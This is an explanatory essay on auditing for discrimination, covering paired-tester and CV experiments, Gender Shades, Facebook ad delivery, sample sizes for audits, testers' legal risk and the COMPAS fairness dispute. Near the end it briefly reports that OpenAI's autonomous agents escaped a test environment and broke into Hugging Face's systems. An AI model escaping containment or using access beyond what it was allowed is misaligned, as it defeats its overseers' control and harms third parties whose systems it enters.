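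HUD has repeated the exercise about once a decade. *Housing Discrimination Study Replication* (1991) describes 3,800 audits conducted in 1989 with essentially the same method. The 2012 round cost $9 million and involved more than 8,000 tests in 28 areas, according to Black America Web's *Housing Discrimination* (2013). By then agents turned minority testers away outright less often, but still told them about and showed them fewer homes than white testers.

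### From testers to CVs

Economists had doubts about using human testers. Two testers will differ in ways an employer or landlord may notice, however carefully researchers match them. Testers also know what the study is for, and may act in ways that produce the result they expect. That was a real possibility in 1977, when a campaign group, the National Committee Against Discrimination in Housing, ran the fieldwork under contract. Because testers are expensive, a study may rely on only a few pairs, so one bad match can distort the result.

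Paper applications avoid most of these problems, and British researchers had been using them since about 1970. The best-known American experiment is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They sent most employers four invented CVs, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one CV and a white-sounding name to the other.

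The names came from Massachusetts birth certificates. The researchers also asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but which the people surveyed did not see as distinctively Black. Each group of applicants had its own voicemail number, so the researchers could tell whom an employer was calling.

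They sent 4,870 CVs, half with white-sounding names and half with Black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the first group and 6.45 per cent of the second. Applicants with white-sounding names were therefore 50 per cent more likely to get a callback. Vecchione and colleagues mistakenly write that Black applicants were about 50 per cent less likely to hear back; the correct figure is 33 per cent.

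A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black-sounding ones. The difference between these two gains is often quoted but is small enough to be chance, although the overall gap in callbacks between white-sounding and Black-sounding names is too large for that.

The random draw allows a conclusion about cause. In ordinary hiring records, a gap between Black and white applicants might reflect something that the employer saw and the researcher did not. Here the draw did not depend on anything else on the CV, so the two groups were alike on average. Both averaged just under eight years of experience, and 72 per cent of each had degrees. Only the names or chance could therefore explain the gap, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 experiments. HUD could not use this argument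 in full, because a tester's race cannot be assigned at random.

### Naming the employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four CVs per vacancy, so they could measure discrimination across a job market but could not tell which employers were responsible. The largest recent experiment of this kind, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), tried to identify such employers by sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. The researchers sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, all in different counties, so that one biased manager could not determine a company's result.

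Employers contacted about 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days. A Black-sounding name lowered the chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the Black applicants' rate. The gap is much smaller than in Boston and Chicago, but this does not prove that discrimination has declined, because very large companies may always have been less biased than the average employer advertising in a newspaper.

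The gap also varied widely between companies. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues concluded that 23 companies discriminated against Black applicants, though their test should have flagged about one of the 23 wrongly. Average gaps differed little between the outside suppliers that ran the companies' hiring websites, so screening software probably does not explain why some employers did worse than others. But this comparison would not detect a bias common to all the suppliers.

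The companies' names came out two years later. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) graded 97 of them, leaving out those with too little data. In the raw results, reported in WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*, the car retailer AutoNation contacted white applicants 43 per cent more often than Black ones. Genuine Parts, which sells car parts under the NAPA brand, contacted them 33 per cent more often. The average gap was 9.5 per cent.

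Extreme results are usually partly due to luck, so the researchers moved each firm's figure towards those of comparable firms, adjusting the noisiest figures most. After this correction, the gap at the two companies averaged 24 per cent. Genuine Parts ranked worst because its figure was more precise than the other company's. The gap at the 14 firms with the best grade averaged only 3 per cent.

Kline and colleagues stress that they were not making a legal finding. But a month after the paper appeared, the Legal Defense Fund (2024), a civil rights organisation, asked the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to investigate both companies.

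### What a callback can't show

Audit studies of hiring usually measure callbacks rather than job offers. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 such studies, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as an offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Researchers have practical and ethical reasons to stop at the callback, since an invented applicant cannot attend an interview and a live tester might take a real candidate's place. Researchers also cannot use invented CVs to test for discrimination in jobs that people get through friends.

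It is harder to establish what a name means to employers, who may read Lakisha as a sign of social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked how educated the mothers of children with each name were, and found little connection with callbacks. Kline and colleagues later offered better evidence by estimating a contact rate for each of their 76 first names without using the race labels. The rates clustered around two values, close to the averages for white and Black names. If class were the main influence, one would expect the rates to vary more among names of the same race, because people's impressions of class vary a lot within each group.

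Some scholars object to the idea of changing race while holding everything else constant. Race affects where people live, which schools they attend and whom they know, so a Black applicant who otherwise matches a white one may not be typical. The finding that employers responded to the names still holds, but an experiment that holds these other differences constant measures only part of the disadvantage that Black applicants face.

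### Testing people who haven't agreed

None of these employers or landlords consented. Researchers lied to them, used up their working time and tried to show that they were behaving immorally or even illegally. Often nobody told them about the experiment afterwards, though Urman, Smirnov and Lasser point out that telling them could itself do harm, for instance by exposing them to legal action.

According to Sandvig and colleagues, the usual defence of experimenting without consent relies on the Belmont Report, which sets out the principles for research on people in the United States. Under those principles, researchers weigh risks against benefits, and can justify going without consent when the knowledge is important enough. Supporters add that the harm is small and that there is often no other way to get the evidence, because an employer who knows which CVs are fake will not treat them as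 real ones.

The defence fails in a 2001 case, in which a Columbia business professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. Two dozen of their owners sued. The letters caused real distress, which his research question hardly justified. Reading a few extra CVs is a much smaller imposition, and racial discrimination is a more serious subject. Publishing employers' names increases the potential harm, since a wrong grade can damage a company that has done nothing wrong. Kline and colleagues estimated that their grades put about 4 per cent of all pairs of firms in the wrong order. That error rate seems acceptable for large corporations with the means to reply, but would be harder to defend for a small landlord.

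Audits of software are easier to defend in one respect. Sandvig argues that a researcher's queries put very little burden on a big platform, while a housing audit takes up part of a landlord's working day.

Financial auditors work with the client's knowledge. Even when the law requires an audit, the company's directors agree the terms, open the books and make the statement that the auditor checks. The rental agents of 1977 had made no statement about how they treated Black customers. HUD acted more like the bloodhound that Lord Justice Lopes said an auditor was not, and went looking for breaches of the Civil Rights Act of 1968.

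People who do not know they are being tested have no reason to deceive the tester, as McKesson's managers deceived Price Waterhouse, but a covert tester cannot ask to see their files. Bertrand and Mullainathan could show that names changed employers' decisions, but not whether employers acted out of dislike, an assumption about skills or something else.

### The lost tie to communities

The CV experiments did not need volunteers like those who tested the Manhattan restaurants. Vecchione and colleagues, who draw heavily on a history by Frances Cherry and Marc Bendick, argue that this weakened the method. Partnerships with community groups took time and did little for an academic career, while journals came to expect more rigorous statistics. Early groups sometimes met the businesses they had tested to discuss the results. Cherry and Bendick use the phrase "villainy without villains" for the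 practice, common in later studies, of sending each employer a single application and comparing totals.

Algorithm auditors can avoid that problem because they usually test one identifiable system, but they have more trouble copying the experiment itself. Much hiring software does not take race or sex as an input, so changing a name may have no effect even if the software is biased in other ways. For example, a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Most auditors therefore compare how real groups fare, though these groups also differ in other ways, and the result depends on whose data they use. Vecchione and colleagues want auditors to disclose whose data they used, and criticise an audit of the hiring company HireVue that reported no bias without describing its data.

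They also ask auditors to examine how people use a system, since a manager can reintroduce bias when choosing from a fair shortlist. *Making Algorithms Public* (2024), which discusses four attempted audits, treats the choice of what an audit should include as political and open to negotiation. On that view, the people affected should have a say in it.

Vecchione and colleagues suggest several ways to involve users in audits, such as asking volunteers to donate their personal data or paying users who report bias. Some users report suspected bias without being asked. In 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Others reported similar gaps, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation, which eventually cleared Apple. The complaints were not a systematic sample and could not show whether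 sex was the cause. Vecchione and colleagues suggest that researchers use such reports to decide what to test more carefully.

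## Testing from outside: face analysis and job advertisements

New York's regulator could resolve the Apple Card complaints because it had the power to demand records, and it examined the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants. Financial auditors have a similar power. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 lets a company's auditor see the books at any time and demand explanations from staff, who commit an offence if they knowingly mislead. American auditors rely mostly on the opinion they sign, because a listed company that withholds its records can expect the auditor to decline to give one. A company faces no similar consequences for ignoring a university researcher.

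Most outside researchers rely on black-box testing, which means judging a system by its outputs for chosen inputs, without seeing its code, data or internal workings. Two well-known audits worked this way, using only the access that any customer could get. One tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and the other tested how Facebook decides who sees advertisements for jobs and housing.

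### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs for an algorithm audit. The first, reading the code, is the only one that requires the company to disclose anything. A code audit can prove that a rule exists, such as a time penalty on rival airlines, but it often can't show what the rule does to real people's data.

A second design is to ask users what they saw, or to have them share their search results. This can prove what real people received, but not why. If poorer users get worse results, the cause could be where they live or what they searched for earlier. People also misremember, and Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which answers to awkward questions were wrong up to half the time. A browser add-on that records each page removes the need to rely on memory, but it doesn't help much with pages about health or money, because people are reluctant to share them.

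In a scraping audit, a program sends a site thousands of requests and records the replies. In 2014, a journalist at The Atlantic used this method to count Netflix's film categories and found 76,897. Scraping shows what a system returns for a given request, but it may reveal little about how the system treats different users, because no ordinary user behaves like the program.

The fourth design is closest to the experiments with matched CVs. Researchers write programs, known as sock puppets, that pose as users. They assign the sock puppets traits at random, so this design can also prove cause. Sock puppets can also pose as people who are hard to recruit for a study, such as those with HIV. The results strictly apply only to invented users, who lack the years of browsing history that a real account has. Sock puppets also feed false data into the system, and enough of it could change the behaviour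 the researchers want to measure.

Finally, researchers can recruit real people to run set searches and send in the results. Sandvig and colleagues preferred this design, partly because American law seemed to let researchers pay people to run the searches but forbid them from using a program that acted like a user, a distinction they found absurd. They saw an early, informal version in BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel company Priceline shared their hotel bids. By comparing bids, the customers came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false.

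### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Developers usually test such software on standard collections of photographs. In one collection, which a US government institute released in 2015, only 4.4 per cent of the people were women with darker skin, so a product could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95 per cent.

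Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The portraits were public, and these parliaments had an unusually high share of women. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers then sorted the faces into two groups, one for the three lighter types and one for the three darker types. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each category covers a wide range of skin colours.

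In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three products, which labelled these shares of the faces wrongly:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper describes these figures as the share of each label that was wrong, rather than the share of each group. The totals don't fit that description, so the authors seem to have swapped the names of two measures.)

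Chance cannot explain differences this large. IBM's product mislabelled one of about 385 lighter-skinned men, or 0.3 per cent, while its error rate for darker-skinned women has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Photo quality was a more plausible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and members had a wide range of skin types. The products still mislabelled between 24 and 36 per cent of darker-skinned women. They mislabelled none of the lighter-skinned women, but there were only 27 of them, and a product with a true error rate of 5 per cent would make no errors on 27 faces about a quarter of the time.

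The audit could not establish the cause because the companies did not disclose which photographs they had trained their software on. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour itself may matter less than face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the training data. Someone with access to that data could have checked this explanation.

### The re-test

In December 2017 the researchers sent their paper to the three companies with the company names removed. They published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii did so about four months later. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Kairos and Amazon.

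| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The re-test is some evidence that public naming works, but it doesn't prove it. The three named companies all improved, most of all on the group they had served worst, and the other two, Kairos and Amazon, lagged behind. But nobody had tested Kairos or Amazon in 2017, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. Kairos also knew about the first audit, since its chief executive had responded to it publicly. The named companies had received private notice as well as bad publicity, and the re-test can't separate the effects of the two. IBM's speed suggests that some of its work had already begun.

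The companies might also have tuned their software to this test. The researchers had not shared the portraits, but anyone could collect them again from parliamentary websites. IBM built its own version of the set and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99 per cent confidence. Neither figure is false, but a customer whose application uses every answer would get the higher error rate.

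I would not give the audit all the credit, but three rivals fixed the same fault within about six months, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

These error rates are now out of date. IBM left the general face recognition market in June 2020. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the features that classify people by sex, age and emotion. Amazon stopped police from using its face recognition software in 2020, at first for a year and later indefinitely.

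Face matching, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, has more serious consequences than guessing sex. Its overall accuracy has improved greatly, but differences between groups have been harder to remove. In 2019 the US standards institute, NIST, tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on software that police were using to search their national database. At one setting, searches wrongly returned a candidate for 0.04 per cent of white people, 5.5 per cent of Black people and 9.9 per cent of Black women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias.

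### Facebook's job and housing advertisements

A face classifier takes a picture and returns a label, so a tester can attribute a wrong label to the classifier. Responsibility is harder to assign in online advertising, because the advertiser chooses which users may see an advertisement and Facebook then decides which of them do. Facebook runs an auction for each free space on a user's screen, based on the advertisers' bids and its own prediction of how relevant each advertisement is to that user.

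In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that advertisers on Facebook could exclude ethnic groups from seeing housing advertisements. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether the audience would be skewed even when the advertiser excluded nobody. They spent a little over $8,500 on their own advertisements and took the results from the reports Facebook gives every advertiser.

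They first tested the effect of competition by running identical advertisements for the same audience on different budgets. The cheapest campaigns reached audiences that were more than 55 per cent men, while the figure for the most expensive was less than 45 per cent. The likely reason is that other advertisers bid more for women, so a small budget loses those auctions. An employer who spends little may therefore miss women unintentionally, even if Facebook's system does not treat the job as better suited to men.

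Next the researchers kept the target audience and budget the same and changed only the content. Bids from other advertisers should then affect every version equally, so any difference between versions must come from how Facebook or its users respond to the content. An advertisement about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was more than 80 per cent men, and one about cosmetics could reach an audience that was more than 90 per cent women.

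To separate Facebook's predictions from users' reactions, researchers made the pictures over 98 per cent transparent. People saw a blank white square, but a computer could still read the image. Facebook continued to send the stereotypically male and female pictures to different audiences. Users couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images automatically and choosing the audience from the start.

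Facebook's reports gave viewers' sex and region but not their race. The researchers therefore used voter records from North Carolina, which list race. They built an audience in which the Black voters lived in some regions and the white voters in others, so that a viewer's region revealed their race. Then they swapped the regions and ran the advertisements again, in case the regions themselves affected the results.

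Finally, they advertised real jobs and homes. With identical targeting, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white in the most extreme case. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female, and the audience for jobs at taxi companies was 75 per cent Black. The Black share of the audience for the housing advertisements ranged from about 51 to 72 per cent.

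Ali and colleagues acknowledge that these figures describe only their own advertisements, not job and housing advertisements in general. A sceptic could also say that Facebook was predicting who was qualified or interested, and that few women apply for lumber jobs. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Basileal Imana and colleagues (2021) addressed much of this objection by advertising pairs of jobs with the same requirements at companies with different proportions of men and women. For instance, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are more often women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to an audience with a larger share of men than Instacart's. The same test on LinkedIn found no such skew.

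### The settlement and later rulings

In March 2019, HUD accused Facebook of housing discrimination, and Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" about its delivery system. The study by Ali and colleagues, published shortly afterward, provided some evidence. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, and settled the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, and agreed to build a system that would bring the actual audience for each housing advertisement closer to the audience the advertiser had chosen. It later extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

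Under the agreement, which was due to run until June 2026, the audience for most housing advertisements had to be within 10 per cent of the target by sex and by estimated race. The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's figures with far more access than the outside researchers had ever had, and a court could settle disputes over what information Meta had to disclose.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana and colleagues confirmed that the new system reduced the skew but found that it also made each person more expensive to reach, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also pointed out that the settlement counts how often Facebook shows an advertisement rather than how many people see it. Meta could therefore meet the target without showing housing advertisements to more people. Guidehouse had better access,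 but its task was to check the agreed measure, and it was outside researchers who questioned whether that measure was the right one.

European equality bodies have since relied on the same kind of test. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements in several countries and used Facebook's reports to see who had received them. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job advertisements, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October. Neither body can force Meta to comply. In the United States, a civil rights group sued Meta in 2025 over how it delivered advertisements for colleges, also relying on outside tests, and a judge in Washington allowed the case to proceed.

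### How many queries an audit needs

Facebook showed the researchers' advertisements millions of times, so chance had little effect on any single result. Most testers have far fewer observations. Suppose an auditor sends a hiring system 100 applications from each of two groups, and the system selects about 30 per cent of both. The usual 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the selection rates is:

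1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) = 0.127

This margin is about 13 percentage points, so the system could favour one group by 10 points and the audit might well miss it. With 1,000 applications per group, the margin falls to about 4 points. Halving that takes four times as many applications, or about 4,000 per group. Even then, the audit would detect a true gap of 2 points only about half the time. Kline and colleagues measured a racial gap of about that size, which is why they needed so many applications.

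One kind of test is easier with software because a program often gives the same answer every time to the same input. An auditor who submits one CV under two names can then see at once whether the name changed the result. The auditor still needs many different CVs to learn how often this happens.

Auditors can usually get more queries more easily than permission to look inside a system. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far extra queries can replace inside access. They trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on invented data about two groups, deliberately making some more biased than others. The task was to estimate each classifier's fairness gap, defined as the difference between the two groups' selection rates.

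A second program acted as the auditor. It received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's answers and estimated the gap from them. At the lowest level of access, it received only yes or no answers. At higher levels, it also received the score behind each answer, and then the classifier's internal calculations, layer by layer.

Greater access to the system's inner workings reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Increasing the number of queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the auditing program was large enough to use them. The small benefit from access makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone.

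The result supports outside testing, but the conditions were favourable. The classifiers had only five inputs each, and the auditing program had been trained on more than 1,000 similar classifiers with known gaps, an advantage no real auditor has. The experiment also covered only selection rates. A false positive rate depends on real outcomes, which queries cannot reveal.

Access mattered much more in a second experiment by Goyal and colleagues, in which the company cheated. When the auditor sent a query, the company sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different query. An auditor who saw only yes or no did no better than chance at spotting the false answers. Auditors got better at spotting them as they saw more of the classifier's internal calculations, which are harder to fake consistently.

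Some companies cheat on tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, and researchers became suspicious in 2014 after measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Testing software covertly, as in the CV experiments, gives similar protection against cheating. An auditor whom the company knows about lacks this protection and so has more need to see the software's internals.

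### The legal risk to testers

For years, covert testers in the United States risked prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorisation. Websites' terms of service usually forbid fake accounts and automated queries, so a researcher who used either was committing a crime on a broad reading of the Act. One of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

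Sandvig and colleagues cited the case of Andrew Auernheimer, whom a court had sentenced to about three and a half years in prison over automated requests to AT&T's public website. An appeals court had already thrown out the conviction a month before they presented their paper in May 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.

In 2016 Sandvig, Karahalios and the computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove sued the government over the Act. Wilson and Mislove, who later worked on the Facebook study, wanted to test hiring websites with fake applicants and jobs. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act, so their plan was lawful.

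The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to see. It left open whether a contract alone can close off part of a computer. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that scraping public web pages probably does not break the Act, and the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely for breaking terms of service.

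Researchers now run little risk of prison, but companies can still sue them or close their accounts. In the 2022 scraping case, hiQ, a firm that collected public profiles from LinkedIn, won on the criminal statute but then lost on breach of contract and accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. In 2021, Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who had recruited volunteers whose browsers recorded the political advertisements they saw. This was a form of user survey, the method that Sandvig and colleagues had expected to cause the least trouble with platforms.

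### What follows an audit

In *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and argued that the outcome depends on an audit's design and institutional setting as well as its method.

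The two cases fit this finding. Buolamwini and Gebru notified the companies and named them together so that each would look bad beside its rivals. Buolamwini later went back to check for changes, a step few academic audits include. The Facebook study had its largest effect through the Justice Department, which could threaten Meta with a trial. Even so, three years passed between the study and the settlement, and in that time Facebook could keep delivering housing advertisements in much the same way.

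Better access would help, and European law now lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. Elsewhere, access usually depends on the company's consent, even after a serious failure. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, as Goyal and colleagues describe it, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. A British company could not lawfully restrict its financial auditor in this way.

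## Two risk scores, and the dispute over what counts as bias

Auditors who cannot get records from a company can sometimes get them from its customers. A sheriff's office in Florida held risk scores for thousands of people it had booked into jail, and the state's open-records law let journalists obtain them. A large teaching hospital had a company's scores for its patients as well as their medical files, and researchers compared the two. In both cases, the records continued after the date of the score, so the auditors could check whether the predictions came true.

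The Florida audit started an argument that continues today, mostly about which figures count as evidence of bias and only a little about whether the figures are right.

### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a scoring program from a company then called Northpointe. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using 137 questions that the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. American courts use such scores to set bail and, in some states, to help decide sentences.

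ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, opened with two arrests in Broward County. Risk-scoring software rated Brisha Borden, a Black teenager who had taken a child's bicycle, as high risk. It rated Vernon Prater, a white man previously convicted of armed robbery, as low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

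Two cases prove very little. Shortly before publication, Northpointe told ProPublica some of the factors behind its scores, such as education and employment, but would not disclose the calculations. Testing the software with invented defendants would not have helped either, since they have no later conduct to compare with their scores.

The reporters therefore worked from real cases, as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. The sheriff's office gave them scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom staff had scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release while a case was pending. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent contained errors.

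Reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. The two-year period came from Northpointe's own guide for users. So did the reason for treating any score of 5 or more as a warning, since the guide explained that supervising agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. For 7,214 people the reporters believed they had two years of records, and 6,150 of those were Black or white:

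| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate: rated low, among those who did reoffend | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more often labelled lower risk than Black defendants who did. Some critics thought the threshold was too low, but when the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rates fell to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, which widened the ratio to more than three to one.

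The reporters also estimated that, among defendants of the same sex and age band with similar records and the same later conduct, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. For a separate score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77 per cent. These estimates are weaker evidence than the table because the reporters sorted people into only three age bands, though age affected the score more than anything else they measured. If the Black defendants within a band were younger than the white ones, part of the effect of age would look like an effect of race.

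The 77 per cent figure has since been cited without its explanation. *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, presents it as the extra likelihood of reoffending that the software predicted for Black people. The figure is their extra likelihood of getting a medium or high score for violence, after the adjustments.

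There was also a mistake in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This raised the overall reoffending rate to 45 per cent, instead of about 36. The false positive rates hardly change, because they concern only people who did not reoffend, but the third row of the table is affected because it counts reoffenders who should have been excluded. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had put its data and calculations online, whereas financial auditors do not publish their working papers.

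### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's researchers responded that summer by pointing to the third row. About the same share of Black and white people flagged by COMPAS reoffended, so a flag implied about the same risk for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity. ProPublica had also reported these figures but had not treated them as a defence of COMPAS.

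A closely related test is calibration, which requires that people with the same score carry the same risk whatever their group. COMPAS roughly passes this test. In a 2016 Washington Post analysis, the statistician Sam Corbett-Davies and three colleagues found that Black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate at each of the ten score levels. If a score of 7 had meant a much lower risk for Black defendants than for white defendants, a judge who took the score at face value would have treated Black defendants too harshly.

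Both sides were right about their own figures, and an invented example shows how that is possible. Two groups each contain 1,000 defendants, of whom 500 reoffend in group A and 300 in group B. In each group, 60 per cent of the people the software flags reoffend, so it works equally well for both by Northpointe's test. It also flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
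|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and carry a flag | 300 | 180 |
| All who carry a flag | 500 | 300 |
| Carry a flag but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the software has to flag more of its members to catch the same share of reoffenders, and two in five of those flags are mistakes. Group A also has fewer members who don't reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged. This can happen even if the software isn't given group membership.

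Chouldechova turned the arithmetic into a formula. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.40, and for group B (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.17. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, at least one of the two error rates must differ between them. In ProPublica's data p was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Barenstein's correction lowers both figures.

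A designer can choose which measure differs between the groups. If the software had to bring group A's false positive rate down to 17 per cent while a flag still meant a 60 per cent risk, it could flag only about 129 of the 500 reoffenders in group A, compared with 300 before. Chouldechova did the same calculation for Broward County and found that COMPAS would have to miss around 70 per cent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent. Alternatively, the designer could raise group B's false positive rate to 40 per cent by flagging more of its members. The error rates would then match, but a flag would mean a 60 per cent risk in group A and a 39 per cent risk in group B.

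Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability rather than a flag. They considered three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, the average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not. All three can hold only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the software predicts perfectly.

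The reason takes a few lines of algebra. In a group where a share p reoffends, let a be the average score of those who do and b the average score of those who don't. Calibrated scores add up to the number of people who reoffend, so:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

This rearranges to p ÷ (1 − p) = b ÷ (1 − a). If a and b are the same in both groups, so is the right-hand side, and p must be too. The only exception is when a = 1 and b = 0, meaning every reoffender scores 100 per cent and everyone else scores zero.

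The theorem also has an approximate version: a system that nearly meets all three conditions must either predict almost perfectly or deal with groups that have nearly equal rates of the predicted outcome. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software. A judge who wrote down a probability for every defendant would face the same conflict, although most judges leave no record that would show it.

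### Which measure should decide

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a measure, though they call calibration crucial for a risk tool. Chouldechova notes that calibration is among the accepted standards for judging educational and psychological tests, so Northpointe could point to a profession that already used something close to its criterion. ProPublica had less precedent for its measure. It took its table of errors from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who had tested a different risk score on 532 men in a work-release programme.

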